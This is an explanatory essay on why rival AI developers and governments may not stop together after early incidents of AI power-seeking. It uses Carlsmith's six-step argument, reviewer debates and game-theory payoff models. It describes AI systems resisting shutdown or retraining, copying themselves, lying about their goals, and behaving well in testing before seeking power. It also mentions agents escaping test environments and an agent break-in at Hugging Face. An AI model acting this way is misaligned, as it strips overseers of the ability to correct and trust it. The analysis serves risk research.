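# Why developers and states may fail to stop together after early AI power-seeking incidents

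## Where the claim comes from

Misaligned power-seeking occurs when an AI system, because of faults in its objectives, gains or keeps resources, access or influence in ways its designers did not intend. Some researchers fear that very capable systems could permanently disempower humanity this way. Weaker systems may misbehave first, in ways that people survive and can study, and many people hope that we will then stop and fix the problem before anyone builds something worse. The objection is that competing companies, and governments that distrust each other, could all see the danger and still fail to stop together.

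Both the hope and the objection appear in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Carlsmith split the worry into six steps, put a rough probability on each, and discussed how people might respond once systems began to misbehave.

### What the term covers

An AI system can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with its objectives. Suppose a program built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price. Its objective was still to make money, so the failure was one of competence. Carlsmith reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that stems from a system's objectives. Such behaviour is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way to make this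 distinction and doubts that it will always be easy to make.

Misaligned AI behaviour can do harm without the system seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system does nothing to stop engineers from stepping in. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers for more computing capacity, or resisted engineers' attempts to take back control of the grid. The harm could then grow, because the system would be working against the people who want to contain it. Carlsmith's other examples of power-seeking include making backup copies of itself, lying to humans about its goals, and resisting attempts to retrain it or shut it down.

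The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek power is instrumental convergence. Money, computing capacity and continued operation are useful for almost any objective. An AI system that makes plans, and whose model of the world is good enough to recognize that these resources are useful, therefore has a reason to acquire them even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. In a small demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The agents still learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary case because the environment was very simple and it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

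### Why it might show first in weak systems

People can stop a weak system more easily than a strong one, and a weak system is worse at predicting when they will. It might predict that a second server would help with its task but fail to predict that an engineer will read the access log the next morning. A more capable system would predict this and hold back or cover its tracks. Carlsmith also expects researchers to try to provoke power-seeking inside closed environments that they are confident they can control.

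Carlsmith calls these early cases "warning shots". This report uses "incident" for any observed case of misaligned power-seeking that people survive and can study, whatever they conclude from it, and "warning shot" for an incident that somebody takes as evidence of a larger danger to come. Carlsmith thinks people should take incidents that way, because if early systems lie to their operators, break out of containment or gain unauthorized access, that is evidence about the methods that produced them, and developers may well use similar methods for the next generation. He would rather have the evidence early, while the systems are still easy to control and researchers have time to work on the problem.

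Nothing guarantees a long run of such warnings. In the most worrying kind of misbehaviour, a system acts well during testing while planning to seek power after release. Only a fairly sophisticated system can do this, because it has to tell a test from real use. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that understanding the benefits of power may be closely akin to understanding the downsides of getting caught. If systems come to understand the second soon after the first, the period of open misbehaviour could be short or absent, even if overall AI progress is gradual.

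### The six steps, and where correction fits

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, covering the years up to 2070. (1) It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that plan with an accurate understanding of how power would help them. (2) There are strong incentives to build and use such systems. (3) It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive enough to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (5) The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (6) This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures still open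 to humanity.

He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Multiplied together, they come to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Correction belongs between the fourth step and the fifth. It means noticing misaligned power-seeking and preventing the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. Sometimes this is easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world is harder to correct. Carlsmith's 40% for step five is in effect the probability that correction fails after damage on the trillion-dollar scale, so in 2021 he thought humanity would more likely than not contain the problem even then. In March 2022, he told a student audience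 at Harvard that he had since raised his probabilities, especially for steps two to five.

### The hope that people will notice and stop

In the same talk, Carlsmith described a cleaning robot that kills the cat in every household that buys the robot. The maker would discover the fault before selling any or recall the product, so we shouldn't expect the robots to reach every home and kill all the cats.

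The researcher Ben Garfinkel applied similar reasoning to advanced AI in 2020, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes as an example of the optimism he disputes. Garfinkel argued that if progress is quite gradual and misalignment is a real issue, signs of it should appear well before the point of catastrophe. In that case, he said, "people presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing", and they will also have the warning they need to work on solutions. He noted that there were no examples so far. People now have incidents to argue over, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

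Others have stated the hope with fewer hedges. In *AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, Shah wrote that his main reason for optimism was that people will see problems in advance and solve them, "because nobody wants to build unaligned AI".

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He finds it plausible that failures will escalate for some time and that people will contain them, and he expects serious ones to lead to product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards and international agreements. A frightening enough failure might even lead to a worldwide ban on certain systems, which would seem impossible in calmer times. He notes that countries such as the US cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. But he argues against relying on such a response.

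### Three reasons not to rely on it

Garfinkel's statement combines three expectations: that the signs will be visible, that the warning will help people find a remedy, and that they will not continue despite the warning in the meantime. Each of Carlsmith's reasons bears on a different one of these expectations.

He first argues that recognising a problem does not solve it, and that more attention may not be enough if the problem is hard. Worse, a developer may correct the behaviour it can see and leave the faulty objective in place. Suppose engineers catch a system lying and retrain it with a penalty for every lie they detect. They want it to learn not to lie, but it could satisfy the training equally well by learning to avoid only the lies they detect. Shah thought this point probably explained his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. He expected the machine-learning community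 to find real solutions, while they expected a "bandaid fix" that would not scale, and he did not know why their intuitions differed.

Two cases from *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, show how much fixing a problem can depend on already understanding the technology. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers were close enough to a working rocket to find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven Apollo craft later sent to land on the moon did so. American air-crash investigators understand aircraft well enough to keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. AI developers start from a worse position. Carlsmith said in his Harvard talk that we are likely to understand how these systems work much less well than we do basically any other technology. People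 may therefore learn from an incident that something is wrong but not know what to change.

The next reason is that power-seeking could become harder to detect as systems become more capable. They get better at modelling what humans want to see and at forecasting which attempts at power-seeking would fail, whether or not anyone has made them safer. If incidents became rarer as a result, observers might conclude that developers had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence which later models had outgrown. But fewer incidents would be expected if either alignment or concealment were improving.

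This report concerns the third reason, which Carlsmith describes by writing that "various actors might still push forward" even if almost everyone knows that existing safety methods are inadequate. Some will think the risk is lower than others do, and some will accept more of it for profit, power, short-term social benefit or an advantage over competitors. He finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious actors will know that existing systems are prone to seek power in circumstances that could really arise, and that people will use those systems anyway, which would pressure the cautious actors to do the same.

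Even if a warning is early and clear, people understand it correctly, and the AI deceives no one, the outcome may still be bad if enough people have something to gain by continuing. Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with an imagined population of genetically engineered chimpanzees that could design vaccines and win elections for their users but were disposed to seize power if they got the chance. If a new pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could produce a vaccine quickly, the pressure to use them would be strong, and most of the people who gave in to it would have decent motives.

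He supports the point with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still an unsolved problem more than thirty years later, partly because so many actors produce them and each has reasons to continue. He concedes that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace. Decision-makers could also suffer severely from it, whereas emitters usually suffer little of the harm they cause, and suffer it late.

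Those differences could matter a great deal, so the comparison is an example of warnings failing rather than a forecast. But the third reason did carry weight with Garfinkel, whose optimism Carlsmith had quoted. Open Philanthropy asked several readers to review the draft report, and Carlsmith later published many of their reviews with his replies. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel said that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views most. He called the treatment of correction "reasonably persuasive" and put the chance of step five at 30%, not far below Carlsmith's 40%. That figure doesn't separate the risk that people carry on knowingly from the risk that remedies fail.

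Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed more about an earlier step in the argument. Garfinkel gave step three a probability of 15%, against Carlsmith's 40%, and found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the case. He observed that some failures are natural to a technology and others are not. Planes crash, for example, but no sensible way of making trousers results in trousers that explode. He thought it an open question where an AI system that kills everyone falls between the two. His overall estimate of catastrophe was 0.4%. So a person can doubt that dangerous misalignment is likely and still agree that people might not stop if it did appear.

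Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote for himself and not for his employer, he described widespread political will as the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. He thought political will might change dramatically as direct evidence of the dangers accumulates and AI affects more people's lives. He also took seriously the worry that any agreement to hold back will have holdouts, and that making them comply will be hard.

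## The argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith's worry that people might push forward after a clear warning depends on several separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others. He did not number them himself, but they fit into six premises:

1. An incident of misaligned power-seeking occurs, and people survive it.
2. Several actors can build or run systems of the same kind.
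3. Each actor bears the cost of its own stopping, while all of them share the danger.
4. The actors differ in how they read the incident and in how much risk they accept.
5. A few holdouts, meaning actors that go on after others have stopped or would be willing to, can keep the danger alive or draw the others back.
6. No authority can bind all of the actors in time.

The conclusion is that the actors may not stop, even if most of them see the danger.

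### What each premise adds

Premise 1 stopped being hypothetical with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Premise 2 matters because a single developer would have nobody to coordinate with. Carlsmith expects that once some actors can build dangerous systems, more will become able to, and that a larger group is more likely to include someone careless. If each actor independently has a 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that at least one falls short is about 14% with three actors and about 64% with twenty. Real actors are not independent, because if alignment turned out to be easy, it would probably be easy for most of them.

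Premise 3 describes a free-rider problem. A developer that stops gives up revenue and its place in the race, but everyone benefits from the added safety, including the competitors that carried on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this can block safety measures even when everyone involved agrees they would help. Carlsmith adds that any single release may raise the total risk only slightly, so the people deciding on it can reasonably think their own restraint would hardly matter, even though many such releases could add up to a catastrophe.

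But developers do bear some of the harm when their products fail. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies also compete to be first, and this has not caused a general collapse in drug safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability prevent it. A large enough AI catastrophe would also harm the people who caused it. So premise 3 should be only that developers have less to lose than everyone put together, not that they have nothing to lose.

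Premise 4 adds that a halt can fail because actors disagree about the risk. Actors with identical beliefs could keep going because of the disadvantages of stopping described in premise 3, but an actor that thinks the incident was trivial will keep going even if those disadvantages are removed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long worldwide halt, acknowledges that experts differ on how hard alignment is and how likely a catastrophe is. Attitudes to risk differ too. Carlsmith points out that people have knowingly risked death for power, their country, an ideology and even a scientific discovery, so decision-makers may keep going even if they endanger themselves.

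Premises 5 and 6 explain why the willing majority might not be enough. A company that leaves the race does not remove the risk from those still in it. A government could compel the companies in its own territory to stop, and Carlsmith was comparatively optimistic about that in his 2026 essay. Countries have treaties and inspection bodies, but no international body has a government's power to enforce its decisions, and he was not sure that anyone should create one. The words "in time" also matter, because an authority that takes ten years to set up is no help if the next dangerous system arrives within a year.

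### Why "may not" and not "will not"

The six premises describe obstacles that the actors might overcome. To conclude that they *will not* stop, one would have to show that each does best by continuing, however frightening the incident.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a model with roughly this result. Two players race to deploy a very powerful AI system. The one who deploys first pays a cost *I* and, if the system turns out to be safe, wins a prize *V*. The probability that it is safe is *π*. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

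- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. With a prize of 100, a cost of 10, a 50% chance of safety and a loss of 200, the leader can expect −60 and the follower −100. If the loss is 2,000 instead, the figures are −960 and −1,000. Going first is still better by 40, although both players would have been better off if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and argues that warning shots will not slow the race because the winner's prize remains afterwards.

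This result depends on strong assumptions. The loser of the race must get little or nothing, and both players must suffer the same loss. If the player who deploys an unsafe system faces an extra penalty, the loss no longer cancels out. If the two split the prize equally, neither gains anything by going first. The model also begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default, so a player never compares deploying with a future in which neither side deploys. But an incident might change that default by giving each side reason to think the other would hold back. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first.

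To say firmly that developers and states will not stop together, one would also have to rule out people changing their minds. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues that today's scepticism about a US–China agreement assumes the danger will remain abstract. If progress is gradual, he expects people to be able to see the threat in what existing systems can already do. Similar predictions have also been too gloomy before. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have expected more nuclear proliferation and more use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. The six premises give good reason to worry about a failure to stop, but they do not show that one is inevitable.

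### What counts as a coordination failure

A coordination failure occurs when actors continue even though each would rather that everyone stopped than that everyone continued. A company can have this preference even if it would never stop alone.

Under this definition, actors failed to coordinate if they all continued even though each could have stopped and, given what it believed and valued at the time, would have chosen for everyone to stop rather than for everyone to continue. Outsiders may find it hard to tell what an actor would have chosen, because a company can say that it would stop if the others did without expecting them to accept the offer.

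Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, proposes a longer test. There must be several independent actors whose choices harm others. Each must do better by going on whatever the others do, yet all must do better if all hold back, and restraint must be very hard to enforce. This checklist is useful, but going on is not always the better choice for each actor. Dasdan's examples include bank runs, and a depositor who is confident that everyone else will leave their money in the bank has little reason to withdraw. The run starts when depositors lose that confidence. Two AI developers could likewise each be willing to stop if they were sure the other would.

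Other failures can look similar from outside, because dangerous systems remain in use. Suppose an AI agent copies itself from a company's servers to machines elsewhere.

- If nobody reads the logs, the company has not noticed the problem.
- If engineers read them but cannot work out how to prevent a repeat, they lack a technical fix. They could still switch off every copy they control and leave it off. The missing fix explains why a halt would have to be long, but not why there isn't one.
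- If the company orders a shutdown and the agent keeps running on machines that nobody can find, the AI system has overpowered the attempt at correction.
- If the company and its rivals understand the danger and judge that going on is worth it, they have made a considered choice.

Only when each of them would rather they all stopped, and they continue regardless, is it a coordination failure.

The distinction between a considered choice and a coordination failure is the easiest to miss, because a choice to continue can also end in disaster. For example, agents at two companies might escape from their test environments. Both companies investigate, blame a badly configured password, and change it. Neither wants a joint halt, because both think they have fixed the problem, but the actual cause is a training method they both use. They have made a dangerous mistake that a better investigation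 could have prevented. A mechanism for enforcing agreements would not have helped, because neither company wanted an agreement.

Two governments might accept that the danger is real and still go ahead because they think the benefits are worth it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives an argument they might use. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch still increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

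These governments may be mistaken too. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, but they could wait while researchers make the technology safer. When Bostrom includes that option, a delay often comes out best in his models, usually one of less than ten years. He also deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. Carlsmith objects that future generations matter a great deal in such a decision. By his rough estimate, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. If he is right, the two governments have weighed the options badly, but this is still not a coordination failure, because each got the joint outcome it preferred. An inspection scheme might solve a coordination failure, but it would not help these governments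 unless they first came to prefer a delay.

Often, some actors in a group will want a joint halt and others won't. Carlsmith notes that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may not want a joint slowdown even if everyone else would comply. If four developers want a joint halt and a fifth does not, the fifth is a holdout, and the failure of all five to stop is not, strictly speaking, a coordination failure. The other four could still fail to coordinate among themselves, if all four would rather halt without the fifth than carry on. The conclusion that the actors may not stop covers both situations.

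### What the actors could halt

What people are trying to stop also matters. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is available, then pausing briefly before full deployment. If two governments agreed with him, neither would want to halt development, so continuing it would not be a coordination failure. They could still fail to coordinate on the later pause.

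A company might withdraw only the model that misbehaved. This is the easiest halt to agree on, but it lets the company train a successor by the same methods and doesn't restrict anyone else. If the model is open-weight, so that anyone can download and run it, the developer can't recall all the copies.

A halt to public release goes further, but staff can still use the unreleased model to write code or help build the next one. The model could also break out of its training environment, or otherwise gain influence in the world, before anyone has chosen to release it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment."

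Also halting use inside the company would prevent much of this, but the company could still train new models. A halt to training would leave existing models in use, and it would not necessarily stop research on better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. If that research continued during the halt, a developer could later resume training and produce a more capable model with the same chips.

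Each kind of halt would also hurt some companies more than others. A company with the strongest unreleased model might welcome a halt to training, which would protect its lead, but refuse to stop using the model internally. A company that is behind might want the reverse. Rivals can easily see whether a company has released a product, but they have more trouble seeing what its staff are running or training. An agreement on release could therefore hold even if an agreement on training failed.

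Actors that agree on what to stop may still disagree about how long to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for an arrangement that allows a long halt even if world leaders later come to think a shorter one would be enough. Carlsmith would prefer a system that sets safety standards for each new stage of development and lets developers proceed when they meet them. He also wants alignment research on real AI systems to continue during any halt. Such research would make the halt more useful but complicate the rules, because inspectors would have to distinguish it from forbidden development.

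### Chimpanzees too useful to refuse

Carlsmith's engineered chimpanzees illustrate how people might come to use a system they know to be dangerous. In his thought experiment, scientists create chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they do low-stakes intellectual tasks in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans for its own sake, so they might seize power if it got them more food and entertainment.

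At first the laboratory can keep its doors shut. But some people want the chimpanzees' help to make a pandemic vaccine or win a Senate seat, and others soon want it to cure cancer, make a billion dollars or gain a military advantage. Those who refuse the help start losing to those who accept it. Each new use gives the chimpanzees more influence outside the laboratory and puts them in situations where seizing power might benefit them. They may not need to deceive anyone. Carlsmith remarked to one of his reviewers that they could end up with a lot of power just because they are so useful.

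The story gives most support to premise 3, because anyone who refuses the chimpanzees' help directly loses the benefits, while everyone shares the danger. It also supports premise 4, since people with different needs and ambitions will accept different risks, and premise 5, since those who use the chimpanzees put pressure on those who don't. It gives much less support to premise 6. Carlsmith does not explain why a government couldn't guard the laboratory, and a single colony of chimpanzees would be easier to guard than software that several companies can build independently. The story also has no incident, and people understand the danger from the start, so we don't learn how they would react to a sudden fright.

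Not all of the examples are coordination failures. If two Senate candidates both use the chimpanzees, neither gains an advantage over the other and both share the danger. They might both prefer a ban, in which case using the chimpanzees anyway would be a coordination failure. But the vaccine would save lives even if every country used it. Everyone might prefer that to a ban, and using it would then be a considered choice, though possibly a bad one.

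### Competing powers as a check

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Open Philanthropy invited to review the report, thought correction would be much easier than Carlsmith suggested. In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he wrote that human society already consists of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. One of his examples was China, which he described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. A milder example was Amazon, which has a great deal of power and aims that differ from humanity's, but which society more or less keeps in line.

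He expected the same to happen with AI. A misaligned system would emerge in a world full of other advanced systems, including ones built for cyber defence, and rival militaries would have strong incentives to use their own systems against it. Governments could also intercept shipments of chips or bomb data centres. He accepted Carlsmith's 65% estimate for power-seeking that causes trillion-dollar damage, but gave only a 20% chance that this would grow into permanent disempowerment, half of Carlsmith's figure.

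Rivals' ability to check one another is a good reason to doubt that one rogue system could take over the world, but little reason to expect competitors to stop building more of them. Rivals can check one another only while each has capable systems of its own. Carlsmith replied that anyone who wants a system to win a fight between rival systems has an incentive to give it more autonomy and resources. If nobody has learned to align these systems, the ones on every side will be misaligned.

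Carlsmith imagined a world dominated by AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched and hold one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. Chimpanzees are in a similar position. No single human rules the world, and humans compete with each other, yet chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them. Aschenbrenner's argument would work if humans kept enough power to keep competing with AI systems. Carlsmith agreed that aligned AI could give them that power. He thought relying on other advantages, such as control of chips and existing armies, was probably a temporary fix at best.

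Aschenbrenner also expected people to stop. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he imagined a particularly scary warning shot leading to a shutdown and then a moratorium, during which narrower AI systems would help researchers solve alignment. Carlsmith answered that a worldwide moratorium on such a profitable industry would be a lot to ask. He also suspected that few systems would be capable enough to frighten the world into a moratorium but too weak to succeed in seizing power.

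The best evidence on Aschenbrenner's side is that competition did not push any country to run human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. In these trials, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a virus to test a vaccine faster. Aschenbrenner thought a country that ran them could have had a vaccine at least six months earlier and gained a huge advantage over the others. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of caution helps, but gave gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as an example of the opposite.

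The vaccine example also differs from AI in its starting point. Drug regulators had to approve vaccines before companies could sell them, so countries could hold back just by following their usual rules. In March 2026, Carlsmith wrote that requiring AI companies to get independent safety approval before proceeding would go far beyond anything they then had to do. Without such a rule, development continues unless someone acts to stop it.

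## When a recognised danger is enough to make rivals stop

Suppose an incident convinces two rival developers that their systems could cause a catastrophe. Each now has a reason to stop, but each also has something to lose by stopping, and how much it loses depends on whether the other stops too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the different situations they could be in. A small model can show how these situations differ.

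### One model, four games

Each actor either halts or continues. If both halt, each gets 0, which is the baseline for everything else. Let *L* be the loss that each would suffer in a catastrophe, *p*₁ the probability of a catastrophe if only one of them continues, and *p*₂ the probability if both do. An actor that continues alone gains *g* from being ahead, and the one that halted loses *l* from falling behind. If both continue, neither gets ahead, and each gains a smaller amount *b*. The expected payoffs are:

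- Continuing alone: *g* − *p*₁*L*
- Both continuing: *b* − *p*₂*L* each
- Halting while the other continues: −*l* − *p*₁*L*

The actor that halts still faces the risk *p*₁, because a catastrophe caused by its rival would harm it just as much.

If an actor expects its rival to halt, halting yields 0 and continuing yields *g* − *p*₁*L*, so halting is better when *p*₁ is greater than *g*/*L*. If it expects its rival to continue, halting yields −*l* − *p*₁*L* and continuing yields *b* − *p*₂*L*, so halting is better when *p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than (*b* + *l*)/*L*. A joint halt will therefore hold if a lone developer would create enough risk. But an actor will halt while its rival continues only if its own participation would add enough risk to what the rival is already creating.

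Take *L* = 100, *g* = 10, *l* = 10 and *b* = 4. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. A joint halt then holds if *p*₁ is above 10%, and an actor will stop alone if its continuing adds more than 14 percentage points of risk. Different estimates of the risk produce four different games:

| Risk if one continues | Risk if both continue | Payoff from continuing alone | Payoff if both continue | Payoff from halting alone | Game |
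|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5 | −4 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 30% | −10 | −26 | −30 | Assurance game |
| 20% | 40% | −10 | −36 | −30 | Halting is always better |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | −21 | −15 | Chicken |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Here, continuing yields 5 instead of 0 if the other halts, and −4 instead of −15 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and get −4, although each would get 0 if both halted.

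In an assurance game, each actor wants to do what the other does. Once both have halted, neither wants to restart, because continuing alone yields −10, which is worse than halting together. If both are continuing, neither wants to stop first, because halting alone yields −30 and continuing yields −26. Both outcomes are stable, but both actors prefer the halt. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a rabbit alone.

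With risks of 20% and 40%, each actor halts even if it expects the other to continue, so they don't need an agreement.

Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each actor would continue if the other stopped, but would rather stop than have both continue. In the stable outcomes, one stops and the other continues. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop. If both try this, they may both continue and get the worst result, a payoff of −21 each.

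In all four cases, both actors prefer joint halting to joint continuation, but this isn't true at every level of risk. At risks of 2% and 3%, joint continuation gives each actor a payoff of 1, so continuing would be a considered choice.

### Why a higher estimate may change so little

Suppose that before an incident, both actors put the risk at 5% if one of them continues and 8% if both do, and that afterwards they put it at 20% and 30%. A joint halt would now hold, where previously each would have broken it. But if both are still continuing when the incident happens, neither has a reason to stop first. An actor that stopped alone would reduce the risk by 10 points, which is worth 10 to it, but it would give up the gain of 4 from continuing and lose 10 by falling behind. Each actor weighs only the danger that its own halt would remove, and the other 20 points would remain because its rival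 is still continuing.

At 40% and 50% the result is the same, with −46 for continuing and −50 for halting alone. But this result depends on counting the gains and losses from competition even if a catastrophe follows, which is reasonable for profits earned in the meantime but not for a lead that the catastrophe would wipe out. If the actors counted them only when they survived, each would stop alone at 40% and 50%, but still not at 20% or 30%.

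Tan's race corresponds to the case where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, so a larger *L* deters nobody. But if each actor adds some risk, a larger loss can make both stop. For example, say the risks are again 5% and 8%, but the incident persuades both actors that they would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100. The 3 percentage points that each actor adds now raise its expected loss by 30, which is more than the 14 it would lose by stopping, so both stop. An incident could therefore have more effect by changing how bad people think a catastrophe would be than by changing how likely they think it is.

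Even in an assurance game, each actor needs some confidence that the other will halt before it halts itself, and the amount varies widely. At 20% and 30%, an actor does better by halting if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that the other will halt too. At 12% and 13%, it needs to be 87% sure. In the second case, a joint halt would last once both had stopped, but small doubts could prevent it from starting.

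### Whether AI competition is an arms race

People who think a halt is hopeless often call AI development an arms race, in which each side has to build because the other will. Grace (2022) objected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the payoffs may be quite different. She began with a simple arms race in which a player loses 1 by building weapons, but takes 10 from the other player if the other doesn't build. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does.

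Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. Nobody would want to build, even if others did, because there would be nothing to win. In a third version, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. The average payoff is then −1 for building alone, −6 if both build, and −10 for abstaining while the other builds. This is an assurance game, since each player wants to do whatever the other does.

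With Grace's payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a 45% chance of destruction, and above 90% a player would abstain whatever the other did. In the model with *g* = 10 and *L* = 100, the first change comes at only 10%. The numbers are invented in both cases, as Grace acknowledges for hers, but her objection holds in both models. Competition alone doesn't show that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because that also depends on how the danger compares with the prize.

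Grace's objection does less to show that a race already under way would end. In her example, the probability of destruction is the same whether one player builds or both do, so a player who abstains while the other builds removes none of the danger. She accepts that doing nothing may make little sense against an opponent who is certain to race. She suggests combining restraint with communication, so that each side learns that the other would also prefer to stop.

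She also describes how one side's restraint could help even if the other carried on. In a more detailed model, each player divides its effort between building AI and making it safe, and half the benefit of one player's safety work reaches the other. Grace found a case in which a player should put all its effort into safety even though its opponent put everything into speed and misaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. The two-actor model can give a similar result. Suppose the risks are 20% and 30%, and an actor that halts does safety research that cuts the risk from its rival's system from 20% to 15%. Halting alone then yields −25, slightly better than the −26 from continuing, so each would stop without waiting for the other, provided its rival would use the research.

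A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, develops Grace's point into a formula. If winning safely has value *W* and doom has value −*D*, a race becomes an assurance game once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. A commenter on the post observed that leaders who hope AI will save them from ageing and death might value winning very highly.

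This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, and the post concludes that fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-actor model, too, the loss from falling behind, *l*, has no effect on whether a joint halt would hold. But it greatly affects how confident each actor must be that the other will halt. If *l* is 60 instead of 10, an actor facing risks of 20% and 30% must be 84% confident, up from 29%. An argument that the rival would do terrible things with a lead can therefore prevent a halt even in an assurance game.

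*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. A preference for everyone stopping is consistent with all four games in the table. Hassabis's answer is some evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would want to carry on even after its competitors had paused. But he was describing what he would advocate, and his company's incentives may differ.

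*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states with unequal capabilities. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. For each state, the paper calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for it to pause if its rival paused, and how bad for it to pause even if its rival raced. Depending on these thresholds, both states pause, both race, or they face an assurance game. In another case, the leader pauses because it is already likely to win, while the weaker state races to overtake it. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly equal in capability. Pausing is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

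They conclude that a moratorium could be in both states' interest, although the room for one currently appears limited. They expect that room to grow, citing open letters, expert statements and polls as evidence that people see losing control of AI as increasingly damaging. These sources are better evidence of public worry than of what governments would do. If this perception first moves the states into an assurance game, each will still need a reason to believe that the other will pause.

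### What more competitors do

With more than two actors, each one's share of the danger may shrink. Suppose the risk is 40% if everyone continues, each actor contributes equally to it, and the gains and losses from competition stay as before. With two actors, each adds 20 points of risk, which is more than the 14 it would lose by stopping alone, so both stop. With three, each adds about 13, so none will stop while the others continue. A joint halt would still hold, because an actor that continued alone would add 13 points of risk to gain 10. With five, each adds only 8, so a joint halt would also break down, because an actor that continued alone would come out 2 points ahead. The total risk if everyone continues is 40% in each case, but with five actors the situation is something like a prisoner's dilemma, whereas with two everybody stops.

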